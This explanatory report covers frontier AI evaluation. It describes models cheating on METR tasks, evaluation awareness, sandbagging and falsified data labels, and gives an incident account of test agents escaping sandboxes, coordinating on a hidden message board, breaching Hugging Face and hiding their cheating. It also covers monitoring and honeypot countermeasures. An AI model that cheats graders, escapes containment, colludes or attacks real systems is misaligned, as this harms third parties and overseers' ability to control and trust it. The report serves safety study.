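Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR does not call any of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure, so it may be too low, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. It could also be too high, because METR can only count the cheating it detects.

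Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. It also pushes the estimate far beyond the task lengths for which METR's tasks give reliable results. AISI's cyber horizon estimates also become unreliable when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks.

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated has the same weakness as leaving out refused questions, because the cheating was not random. METR had no data left for several long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limit. The top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the model's ability.

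METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable fallback, but reasoning from the trend works badly for models that depart from it, which are the ones testers most need to catch.

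How much a model cheats also depends on the test. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect the amount of cheating. UK AISI found a large effect of wording in a related experiment with Astra. It simulated difficult cyber tests and counted how often the model attacked targets outside the assignment. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

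### Noticing a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may cause scores that are too low. Discussions of it often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that a model notices a test, that it then behaves differently, and that it scores lower on purpose.

There is plenty of evidence that models notice tests. Testers usually measure this by having another model search the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. In a simulation based on 54,218 real internal coding tasks, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When several models did the original tasks, the rate was 0.76%.

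The rate was much higher in scenarios written to tempt a model into deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of runs at the second-highest effort. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

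These rates are based only on what a model writes, so they miss cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. They can also include idle speculation, because a model can remark that a task might be a test without believing it or acting on it.

Almost all of these figures come from tests of conduct. In capability tests, models commonly notice that they are being tested, but this is often harmless, because a security puzzle with a hidden string is obviously a test. In the ExploitGym experiment, OpenAI told the model checking for awareness to ignore general remarks about being evaluated and to look for signs that Astra had recognised the bait.

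### Behaving differently

Anthropic has some of the best evidence that a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested, because it changed the model's internal activity instead of only reading what the model wrote. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in September 2025. In about 13% of cases, the model told its testers it thought it was being tested or refused to answer, and it generally behaved unusually well once it recognised a test. Anthropic then suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases misbehaved more.

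When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so this awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles, and that the model doesn't intend to fool the testers.

OpenAI checks for the same problem by separating reasoning about graders or monitors from behaviour that seems to follow from it. It calls such behaviour "oversight gaming" if it undermines what the test was meant to measure. A model makes this judgment by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. In the coding simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned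 being tested. Astra's better conduct there is therefore not explained by awareness of testing that the models stated, though it could still reflect awareness they did not mention.

A model that notices a test tends to behave better, so tests of conduct probably make models look better behaved than they are. The effect on ability scores is less clear. A model that thinks about how its work will be graded may try harder, or it may cheat, as Sol did in METR's tasks, and both raise the score. It may also give up early because it suspects that a task has no solution. When Astra reasoned about the test in the hardest ExploitGym problems, it was mostly about whether they were intentionally impossible. A model that stopped for that reason would score too low without deliberately hiding its ability.

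### Scoring lower on purpose

A change in behaviour counts as sandbagging only if the model underperforms deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to. That is a good reason not to rely on detection alone, but it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without such instructions. The experiments with password-locked models have the same limit, because those models were trained to underperform.

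Evidence that a released model has sandbagged a dangerous-capability test on its own initiative is much weaker. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging in biology, partly because Sequitur's tests showed much larger gains than OpenAI's own. But a model can improve at planning a laboratory process, which Sequitur tested, without improving at troubleshooting questions. Mowshowitz also uses "sandbagging" broadly, to include a model that was "less inclined to do well" whether or not it chose to be. Such a change in behaviour is easier to believe than a deliberate plan.

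One of Apollo's experiments shows that models sometimes falsify work unprompted. OpenAI reports that in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. The false labels distorted the project's data but did not make the model look less able. UK AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted and found no cases.

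### Checking a doubtful score

Reading transcripts is the most direct check, and it exposed the leaked hint in the protein test. It works much less well for sandbagging because, according to OpenAI, it is difficult to distinguish a deliberate mistake from a genuine one by looking only at a model's actions.

Outside testers may not see a model's reasoning at all. In long simulated cyber runs, UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it expected from the ordinary user interface were missing. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, which makes its count of cheating more trustworthy. But METR warns that if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have learned to avoid detection.

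Testers can also compare a score with the model's results on similar tasks and with the scores of earlier checkpoints. A score is worth checking if the model solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind, or if the score drops suddenly, as it did in the protein-binding test, from 7.6% for Sol to 0% for Astra.

A fall in score can also have innocent causes, such as a change in refusals or chance. On a test with 60 questions, a model whose true success rate is 63% will usually score between about 51% and 75%, so a five-point drop is little evidence of a real decline. Comparisons also miss a model that underperforms by a similar amount on every related task, or has done so since its earliest checkpoint, because none of its scores then stand out.

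Fine-tuning can recover an ability whether the model hid it on purpose (sandbagging) or the testers prompted it badly, so it is useful even when nobody knows why a score is low. A large gain therefore does not prove sandbagging. The lack of a gain may only mean that the demonstrations used for fine-tuning were too weak. Outside testers need the developer's permission and technical help to fine-tune a model whose weights are secret.

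More realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. To measure how realistic its coding simulation was, OpenAI showed a model pairs of runs, one from the original work and one from the simulation, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the simulation was convincing but not perfect.

Making dangerous-capability tests this realistic is much harder because testers have to use harmless stand-ins. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in AISI's simulated networks. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior. It also notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment. A model's statement that a target is fake is therefore weak evidence that it would leave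 a real one alone.

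## How are dangerous tests kept from harming real systems?

To measure a model's full ability to attack computers, testers switch off its classifiers, give it hacking tools and a large token budget, and reward it for persisting when an approach fails. These conditions also make real harm more likely if the sandbox fails. Biology testers limit the danger by using harmless stand-ins, but a model in a cyber test can carry out real attacks on any system it can reach.

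Testers repeat these tests thousands of times, so behaviour that is very unlikely in any one run can become likely over the whole test. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a real system in each run, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 10,000 runs. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that models they were testing had attacked real systems.

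### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models without their production safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

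The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but the board let hundreds use what a few had discovered. Some agents read the messages and refused to join.

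The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the hidden strings that counted as answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores. Better protection for the answers would not have removed their motive for the attack.

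The evidence for the motive is good but incomplete. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but they were so long that it had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified information while trying to hide their cheating. METR describes these falsifications as small in scale, but they show that a transcript may not be a complete record of what a model did.

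Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board. Testers need hard tasks and large budgets to find a model's limits, so they cannot avoid this risk by making the test easier.

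### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
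| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software service |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
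| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

OpenAI's staff had noticed both the messages and the internet access, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant these were and repaired the service without recognising that agents were working together. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

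### The breaches at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs. All six runs used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

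Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' conduct, but withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued its attack when rerun, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. An open connection made the breaches possible, but closing it would not make the models less willing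 to cause harm.

A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticises Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest of the three incidents, which happened in April. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

UK AISI detected its incident much sooner, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began. The team contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found that agents had targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. The agents went beyond their task using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, so this was not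 a failure of isolation.

### New rules for running tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. By the end of August it had resumed internal and external tests under rules set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to these rules.

By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this restriction before every evaluation. They must also have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond what the test allows.

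The instructions must specify which targets and actions the test allows. Anthropic recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." The recommended wording still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, when the alternative would be false and may lead the model to conclude that real systems are simulated. AISI also found support for explicit limits when it tested how instructions affected GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its assignment.

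During the run, a monitor given these limits must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model exceeds a limit. Anthropic's monitor can block an action before the model carries it out.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the wider computing cluster. An agent that gets past the sandbox controls should still face those around the cluster. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

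OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On June 27, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring using lessons from that incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. Anthropic found that a monitor reading transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors therefore need to check a model's actions as well as its explanations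 for them.

The sandboxes can also fail. Help Net Security reports that agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped isolated virtual environments in controlled security tests. OpenAI used the results to fix software and tighten its network restrictions. The second set of network controls is necessary because of escapes like these.

### Testing whether a model stays within bounds

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by running an ExploitGym experiment with planted targets, which it calls a honeypot test. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in more than half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked them.

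On September 9, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card about how to interpret this result. Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general, but had not included honeypots to prepare it for this test. That makes the improvement more convincing than if Astra had practised on the same problem, although OpenAI stresses that the test is narrow.

Even a very low rate of attempted attacks can matter over many runs. In tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the planted service 99.93% of the time. At that rate, it would try to attack the service about seven times in 10,000 runs. OpenAI saw no attempts when the model had the instructions.

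Another OpenAI test gives a model an ordinary browsing task and access to a simulated message board that encourages misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% and never followed the improper instructions. This test is closer to what happened at Hugging Face, where messages from some agents drew others into the attack, but a prepared message board is less persuasive than hundreds of agents answering one another.

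In a simulation of the incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer models also do better than that model, but by a smaller margin. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

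### Handling the flaws and the models

A successful test can produce dangerous information, such as a working exploit for software that people still use. Developers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the software's maintainers about the flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing details. OpenAI is using this process to disclose the two zero-days that Astra found during its test on recent Chrome flaws. OpenAI had also reported a flaw in the shared software service to its maker on July 6, but two days later agents exploited a different flaw.

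Maintainers have to confirm each report, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. If this took two hours per flaw, the 588 previously unknown Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited would take one person 1,176 hours, or more than 29 working weeks. Anthropic reduces the burden by having contractors check its most serious findings first. GPT-6 Cyber also proposed fixes for some of the Firefox flaws it found, though maintainers still have to review them.

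Until the fixes are ready, developers must protect their list of flaws, the exploits and the test transcripts, all of which could help an attacker. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but initially withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

Model variants with reduced safeguards need similar protection. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's separate classifiers but would still have to overcome its trained refusals. A helpful-only variant lacks most of those refusals. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can use them. It also requires Astra models to pass behavioral tests before staff can use them internally.

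### How much realism is lost?

Tighter isolation can lower a capability score because a model in a sealed environment has only what the testers provide, while real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and use online services. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce real systems, and that testers should disclose what their results leave out. It also calls for public funding for secure cyber ranges.

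Many tests lose little realism when they are cut off from real systems. Claude Mythos Preview found its zero-days on a sealed-off computer, and the Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber range without internet access. Testers can also supply local copies of software and documentation. Tests of attacks that depend on cloud services or on deceiving people lose more realism, because simulations of these leave out much of what a real attacker would encounter.

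More realistic simulations also make it more likely that a model will mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's research model spent a long time testing whether its connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Testers therefore should not rely on a model to recognise when it has left the test.

Anthropic's rule that testers should confirm a task is solvable is also hard to apply to the most informative tests. Nobody can know beforehand whether a search for zero-days will succeed, and the experts who reviewed AISI's hardest range found no complete route through it. Testers could keep such tests by letting the model report that it is stuck and stop without penalty, but the model may then give up on a problem it could have solved.

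Some safeguards may make tests only slightly less realistic. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Testers could keep instructions about permitted targets while switching off the classifiers that block hacking. They would need to run the same tasks with and without those instructions in a securely isolated environment, to check that the instructions reduce attacks on other systems without reducing the model's success on its assigned target.

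## Why is it hard to compare one model version with the next?

The difference between two models' test scores reflects any changes the testers made between the two reports, as well as any change in ability. Irregular published two sets of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, which show how large the effect of testing changes can be. The first set appeared in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which compares Sol with the older GPT-5.5. Irregular published the second when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

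| Test | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra, second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) | 86 of 226 (38.1%) |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |

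On the same FrontierCyber challenges, Astra's success rate was about two and a half times as high as Sol's, but it was four times as high as Sol's first reported result. The two models scored almost the same on evasion in the second report, but Astra would look slightly worse if compared with Sol's score in the first.

The number of short tasks each model solved at least once also misleadingly suggests a decline, from all 22 for Sol in the first report to 20 for Astra in the second. Astra's average in the second report was at least as high as Sol's in all three groups.

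### The tasks change

FrontierCyber changes over time because it uses real phones, databases and other products, which their makers keep updating. An update can remove the flaw that made a challenge solvable. A challenge can also become easier when someone publishes a flaw that a model would otherwise have to find.

For each evaluation, Irregular records a snapshot that lists the challenges, software versions, settings, scoring rules and date. It compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. If it tested one model in June and another in September, the comparison would be unfair even on the same snapshot, because flaws that were unknown in June could be public by September.

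One of Sol's successes shows how much the date of a test can matter. The challenge was to run code outside a sandbox. The developers of the software Sol was attacking had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, but the version in the test did not have it yet. Sol noticed the fix, worked out what flaw it repaired and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. If the test had begun an hour earlier, Sol would not have had this clue at the start. Four days later, the developers released a version that included the fix.

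Neither report explains why Sol's FrontierCyber score rose from 9.6% to 15%. The second snapshot had 29 more challenges, and Sol solved 15 more. If all 15 were among the new challenges, Sol solved about half of those, a much higher rate than its first score. More likely, some of the original challenges also changed or Sol had better luck. A generally better set-up is less likely, because Sol's averages on the other tests fell slightly.

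The choice of tasks can also put an older model at a disadvantage. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse requests written to get around their safety training. Other AI models wrote these requests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra. A capability test made up of problems that the previous model failed would have the same bias. The older model would score near zero, while a new model of equal ability could solve some of the problems because it had different weaknesses or better luck.

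### The model changes under the same name

Testers may get several checkpoints of a model before its release. On UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, this doubling could easily be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. There were 9 successes in the 20 attempts. If those successes fell at random, the probability that exactly k of them would belong to the first checkpoint is:

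P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9−k) / C(20, 9)

The probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 add up to about 18.5%. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so p ≈ 0.37. Equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap of this size or larger more than a third of the time.

The later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. The later checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished AISI's industrial range, which the earlier one never did, but the ten attempts on The Last Ones give little idea of how much better.

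A model can also change after its release. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The latest versions are a fair comparison for someone choosing a model today, but readers who want to know how fast abilities are growing need scores for the versions first released.

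### The safeguards change

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra separate the effect of safeguards from that of the model, because all the variants came from the same checkpoint. In a test of getting past DNA-screening software, the first variant with the biological classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier models' pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

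A tester who used only the updated variant would have found no ability, while one who used only the first would have found a great deal. Both could accurately describe their set-up as "classifiers off", because the two variants differed in their trained refusals.

Refusal counts do not fully describe a model's behaviour. In some runs, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to get past the screening. SecureBio notes that the user could apply that help to a harmful sequence. A grader that looks only for refusals would count such a run as full compliance, while one that checks whether the dangerous sequence got through might count it as a failure. Neither grader would measure how useful the advice was.

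### Scaffold, budget, price and grader

The same model can get different scores with different scaffolds. For Sol's first FrontierCyber result, Irregular reported the success rate with whichever scaffold worked best. This is a sensible way to measure full ability, but the best score tends to rise with the number of scaffolds tried. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving each of 226 challenges with any of five scaffolds. By luck alone, the best of the five scores would average nearly 18%. Testers therefore need to try about as many scaffolds with the old model as with the new one.

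The tools a scaffold provides also affect scores. OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's World-Class Biology score because the company had given web access to that model alone.

Differences in token budget can be harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens per run, while Mythos Preview had 100 million when it finished the range, so part of the improvement came from the larger budget. A limit can also hide an ability completely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, and a 50-million-token limit would have stopped at least half of its successful runs early.

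Price changes between model versions affect comparisons of what an attack costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that input and output prices are 20% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Cached input, which is text the system has recently processed and can reuse, is 60% cheaper. A long cyber attack uses a lot of cached input because the scaffold keeps sending the model its earlier work.

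The cost of a median run on Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI reports that AISI calculated these costs from public prices, so part of the fall comes from OpenAI's price cut. OpenAI now charges $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. The discounts imply that these prices were previously $10, $1 and $50.

If the median token count and the median cost describe the same run, OpenAI's price cut explains roughly $70 of the $261 fall in cost, and the model's greater efficiency explains the rest. AISI's figures do not show how many tokens of each kind the model used, but any mix of 73.1 million tokens that costs $168 at the new prices would have cost between $237 and $245 at the old ones.

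Graders change too. OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare scores from older system cards directly with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets evolve. Within three weeks of publishing Astra's card, OpenAI had updated some of the tests of the model's conduct and added an appendix with the new results. Astra therefore has two sets of results for some tests, although its ability had not changed. OpenAI probably also moved to an offline version of ExploitGym, which had a similar effect on GPT-5.6-Cyber's scores.

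### What saturation does to a comparison

Even with the same tasks and settings, equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in score. A simple statistical model shows why. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both measured on the same scale. The chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below, but never reaches either. The table shows how the chance changes as ability rises from 0 to 1.

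| Task difficulty | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (b = −4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| Medium (b = 0) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| Very hard (b = 4) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |

The improvement in ability is the same in all three rows, but only the medium tasks show it clearly. On a test of 60 very easy tasks, the new model's average score would be less than one task higher than the old model's, so a saturated test can make progress appear to have stopped. A test that is much too hard can also hide progress until models can solve some of it, and then scores rise quickly.

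The same formula can turn a score back into a difference between ability and difficulty:

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

One of OpenAI's safety tests measures how often a model resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The gain is only 3.6 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth of its previous level. In the formula, the gain is 2.9 units, enough to raise a score of 50% to 95%.

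Such calculations become unreliable as scores approach 100% because a few faulty tasks affect the score as much as the model's ability does. At 100%, the formula gives no finite result. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores show that Astra is better at this kind of task, but they set no upper limit on how much better. Later models also cannot improve on Astra's score.

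Irregular points out that a saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a given level, reveal a loss of ability, or compare smaller models. That may be enough for a developer whose threshold lies below the test's ceiling.

### Rerunning the older model

The most direct way to compare two versions is to test them together, on the same tasks and with the same settings, as Irregular did for Sol and Astra. This is often affordable. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range would cost about $5,000 at AISI's median cost per run, which is little compared with the five months AISI spent building it.

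Access is a bigger obstacle, because a developer may have withdrawn the old model or stopped offering outside testers the reduced-safeguard variant they used the first time. Rerunning an old public test also doesn't correct for contamination, which usually favours the newer model because its training data extends to a later date.

Using the same scaffold for both models may also be unfair. Engineers usually develop a scaffold while working with one model, so its prompts, tools and limits suit that model. A newer model may plan differently or need less guidance. The Indian Express reports that in Codex, OpenAI's coding environment, GPT-6 Astra can save notes and retrieve information from earlier context windows. A scaffold built for an older model may replace earlier text with a short summary and offer no way to recover the original, which would take away an ability that Astra has in Codex.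 A scaffold built around Astra's notes could put an older model at a disadvantage, because the older model may save the wrong information.

Limits on the number of turns raise the same problem, as GPT-5.6 Sol's shrinking lead on ExploitBench showed. A higher limit helps a slower, more cautious model more than one that does a lot in each turn.

Testers can give each model the scaffold that suits it best. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the comparison then depends again on how well each scaffold is built. Developers know their own models best, and SecureBio notes that OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. If testers get such advice for only one of the models, they may mistake better elicitation for greater ability. Reporting each model's score with both a shared scaffold and its best scaffold would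 let readers see how much the choice matters.

### Curves, costs and held-back tasks

Testers can plot each model's score over a range of token budgets instead of choosing one. The curves may cross. Suppose model A scores 45% with 10 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase, while model B scores 35% and gains 15. The two are equal at 100 million tokens, and B is 10 points ahead at a billion. A report that used only the smallest budget would rank A higher, even though B would be more useful to an attacker who could pay for a billion tokens.

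Curves of success rate against token budget cost more to produce than single scores, and they can't distinguish two models that both succeed every time at every affordable budget. Comparing models at equal token counts is also imperfect, because one model may need fewer tokens for the same work. On OpenAI's test of long professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra while using 22% fewer output tokens. The gap might have been larger if both had used the same number of tokens.

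Cost per success can still distinguish two models that both solve every task. To remove the effect of pricing, Irregular assumed the same price per token for Sol and Astra, and found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper. Assuming equal prices is right for comparing the models' efficiency, but a security team estimating what an attacker would pay needs the real prices.

Average cost per solved task can make a better model look worse. Suppose the old model solves ten easy tasks at $10 each. The new model solves those at the same cost, plus ten hard ones at $100 each. Its average is $55, more than five times the old model's, only because it can also solve the hard tasks. Testers can avoid this by comparing costs only on tasks that both models solve and reporting the additional tasks separately.

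To deal with contamination, testers can keep tasks unpublished or build new ones from recent material. OpenAI did the second with its 20 browser flaws from June to August 2026. According to The Indian Express, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, so the flaws were new to it. Material from the autumn could describe those flaws, so OpenAI would need another set for a model trained on it. The new set might be harder or easier, which would again make the scores impossible to compare.

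Running the older model on the new set solves most of this problem, because material too recent to be in the new model's training data is also too recent to be in the old model's. Private tasks stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them for fairness or errors. Testers also have to send these tasks to the developer's servers each time they test a model, so the tasks stay secret only if the developer keeps them out of later training.

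### Combined indexes

A combined index uses results from many tests to place models on a single scale, including models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on one test and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit ahead under the logistic formula. On a harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit ahead of B. C is therefore two units ahead of A, and the formula predicts that C would score 88% on the first test.

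The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, and accounts for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. Anthropic and OpenAI compute their own versions of the index.

An index handles saturation better than a single test, because harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. The scale continues as long as some models take both the old and the new tests, which links them. But if the testers ran B with a larger budget on the second test than on the first, C's measured lead over A would be partly wrong, and the error would carry over to every later model linked through that test.

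The formula also treats a model's ability as a single number. If a model improves in programming but not in virology, the index shows an average improvement that describes neither field. An index is therefore useful for measuring the general pace of progress but a poor basis for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Mowshowitz notes that the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's index is very small, yet only GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

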